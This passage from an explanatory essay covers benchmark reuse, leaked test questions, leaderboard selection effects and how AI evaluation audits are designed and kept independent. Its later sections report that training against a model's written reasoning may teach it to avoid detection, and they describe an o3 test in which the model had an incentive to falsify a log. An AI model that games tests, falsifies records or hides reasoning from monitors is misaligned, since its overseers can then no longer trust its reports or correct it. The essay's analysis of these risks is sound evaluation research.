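1. The custodian of the held-out data sets a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget, such as ten alarms.
2. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm calculates its accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
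3. If the two figures differ by less than the threshold, to which the algorithm adds a little random noise, the analyst receives only the training accuracy.
4. If they differ by more, the analyst receives the held-out accuracy with some noise added, and the budget falls by one.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering and the custodian needs new data.

If a model had 80% accuracy in training and 78% on the held-out data, the analyst would usually receive the answer 80%. If the figures were 85% and 78%, the answer might be 78.6%, and nine alarms would remain. Most answers show only that the two figures roughly agree, and the noise hides the effect of any single record. The analyst therefore learns too little about the held-out data to fit a model to its quirks.

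Dwork and colleagues tested this on 20,000 artificial records, half for training and half held out. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin flip, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both halves but only about 50% on new data. With Thresholdout, the classifier did not overfit the held-out data, and its reported accuracy was within about 4 percentage points of its true accuracy.

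The guarantee requires far more data than the experiment suggests. Using the constants in the proof, the algorithm would need about 17 million held-out records to answer 1,000 queries with a budget of ten alarms and a 95% chance that every answer is within 10 points. The experiment used looser settings, which the proof does not cover. Few AI benchmarks have more than a few thousand questions, so a developer could use the procedure but not rely on the guarantee.

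Thresholdout also protects only against fitting the particular records. It does not detect a bias that the training and held-out scores share, such as a judge's preference for long answers.

### How much damage reuse has done

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork et al., 2014) cites competitions on the website Kaggle, where participants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a public ranking. A separate test, used once, decides the winner. According to the paper, comparing the two scores often revealed significant overfitting. But *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) made this comparison for more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

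Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, studied two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for almost a decade, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divided the drop into three parts:

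old score − new score = effect of reuse + difference in difficulty + sampling error

With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error was at most about one point. Recht and colleagues compared many models, because one model's scores can't show whether a drop came from reuse of the old test images or from harder new ones. The newest models lost less accuracy than older ones, and the order of the models barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after years of tuning on the same images.

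The best model's smaller drop is partly an effect of the percentage scale, because its error rate nearly tripled while the older model's only doubled. On a scale based on the normal curve, accuracy fell by about 0.45 standard deviations for both. So the new models were not clearly more robust, but their scores were no more inflated than the older models', and the conclusion that the new images were harder still stands.

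These results concern competitions and image classifiers from before the chatbot era. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found a less reassuring case in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The site converts the votes into a rating. A few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

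To see how much this might help a company, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so noise could easily explain the difference, but a company that could choose to publish only the higher rating would still benefit. With those margins, the checkpoint calculation implies that the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so part of any gain from choosing among them would have been real. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same site, but anyone with access could repeat the experiment.

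Kaggle used a final test to replace the scores that participants had used to choose their models, whereas Chatbot Arena published the selected score itself. The Kaggle findings therefore support keeping a final test in reserve, and give little reason to trust a leaderboard without one. A stable order of models isn't enough reason to trust the scores either, because scores that are all inflated by the same amount keep their order.

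### Leaked questions

Developers train language models on text from the web, where people post benchmark questions, answers and discussions of both. Evaluators can also leak a private test by using it, because testing a model on its developer's servers sends the developer the questions.

Suppose a model scores 90% on the target measure and 70% on the audit, a gap of 20 points. Half of the audit questions then enter the training data, and the model memorises the answers. It gets 100% on that half and still 70% on the rest, so its audit score rises to 85% and the gap shrinks to 5 points. An analyst might conclude that the developer had dealt with the gaming. Testing the model on equally difficult new questions would expose the leak, because it would still get 70% on those, 15 points below its score on the old ones. The ordering test can help too, but only if the model saw the questions in their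 published order.

Practice on similar questions can have much the same effect as leaked answers. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, whose questions resemble Chatbot Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little. Some of the gain may be real, since the questions came from real users, but it is weak evidence of the model's general ability. Access to such data was also very uneven, with OpenAI and Google each receiving about a fifth of all the data from the site.

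Keeping a test private prevents the model from finding it on the web. To keep the questions from the developer as well, an evaluator has to run the model on separate machines or rely on the developer's promise not to store the questions. Regularly replacing the questions helps because those written after a model's training ended can't have leaked into it. Koretz and Béguin's audit questions for school tests need to be replaced every year for the same reason.

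New questions still have to differ from the old ones. Chatbot Arena's users write questions every day, but Singh and colleagues found that many were identical or nearly identical to questions from earlier months, so training on one month's questions would help a model answer the next month's. The share of questions in English also fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, so a model's results could change because the users had changed.

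### When an alarm has consequences

An audit is useful only if somebody acts on its results, but acting on them can favour gaming that the audit misses. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models. Seventy are honest, 20 game their tests using a method that the audit catches 90% of the time, and 10 use a method that it never catches. The developer discards the 18 models that the audit flags. The share of models that game their tests falls from 30% to about 15%, so the audit has helped. But 10 of the 12 gaming models that remain use the method that the audit can't detect. If that method also raises the target score, and the developer releases the model with the highest score, it will probably be one of those 10.

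An audit measure can lose its independence without any model trying to evade the audit. Retraining a model whenever it sets off an alarm weakens that independence further, because training then reinforces any behavior that avoids the alarm, honest or not. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a model's written reasoning, or against detectors that read its internal activity, may teach it to avoid detection.

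Their results include an ambiguous case of this kind, from a test that gave o3 a strong incentive to falsify a log. Alignment training took place between the end of capability training and the model's release. Over that period, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and written metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell these explanations apart.

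People who run their own audits can simply switch them off. Local governments in the United States operate many of the air monitors whose readings can put their counties in breach of the law. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors stopped working when local governments forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. Satellite data could fill in some of the missing readings, which would make a shutdown less useful.

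A developer can limit these effects by repairing the target measure instead of training the model to avoid the alarm. If an audit exposes a faulty test suite, correcting the suite removes the opportunity for gaming and teaches the model nothing about the audit. The developer can also keep a separate audit that is never used to choose which models to discard or retrain, and run it occasionally to check whether the regular audit still works.

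Satellite data served as an independent check on American air monitors. The data would lose some of their value if regulators began to penalise counties for satellite readings, because the satellite passes at the same time every morning and a factory could wait until the afternoon to pollute.

### Who holds the audit, and what renewal costs

An outside auditor prevents a developer from choosing the questions or withholding bad results, but the auditor needs to be independent too. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities where outside firms run the pollution monitors. Which firm a city got was unrelated to the city's characteristics, and no firm worked in its home city. But cities bought other services from the firms that ran their monitors, and measured pollution fell around the time they signed the contracts. The air could have become cleaner, so ruling out favourable treatment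 by the firms requires a separate measure of pollution. An AI evaluator that sells other services to a developer, or needs the developer's permission to test its next model, is in a similar position.

Secrecy makes it harder for others to check the custodian. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of private evaluators, who hide some or all of their methods. A custodian can keep the questions secret and still publish how many times each developer has used the test. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish the score of every version it tests and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time.

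When the total number of questions is limited, using new ones for each audit makes each result less precise. If an evaluator has 1,200 questions and uses them all at once, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points. Dividing them into six sets of 200 allows six fresh audits, but each then has a margin of about 7 points.

A new set may also be harder or easier than the old one. Recht and colleagues carefully copied the original procedure, and ImageNet scores still fell by at least 11 points. Running the same older models on both sets gives an estimate of the difference in difficulty, as with the two European car tests, but each estimate adds error. If each has a standard error of 2 points, a comparison across five renewals has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

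Evaluators depend less on any one audit if they combine different methods, such as hidden tests on every version, expert grading of a small sample and occasional checks on ordinary use. A single audit can miss a lot. In the CHERRL experiments, for example, a general benchmark with its own judge missed most of the damage. If three audits each miss 30% of gaming for unrelated reasons, together they miss less than 3%. If all three use the same language model as a judge, they may still miss nearly 30%.

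An old audit may still be worth running for continuity if it takes few resources. Leaks and repeated selection tend to narrow the gap between the metric and the audit, so a wide gap on an old audit still deserves investigation. A narrow gap is no longer reassuring, so the evaluator needs questions nobody has used before.
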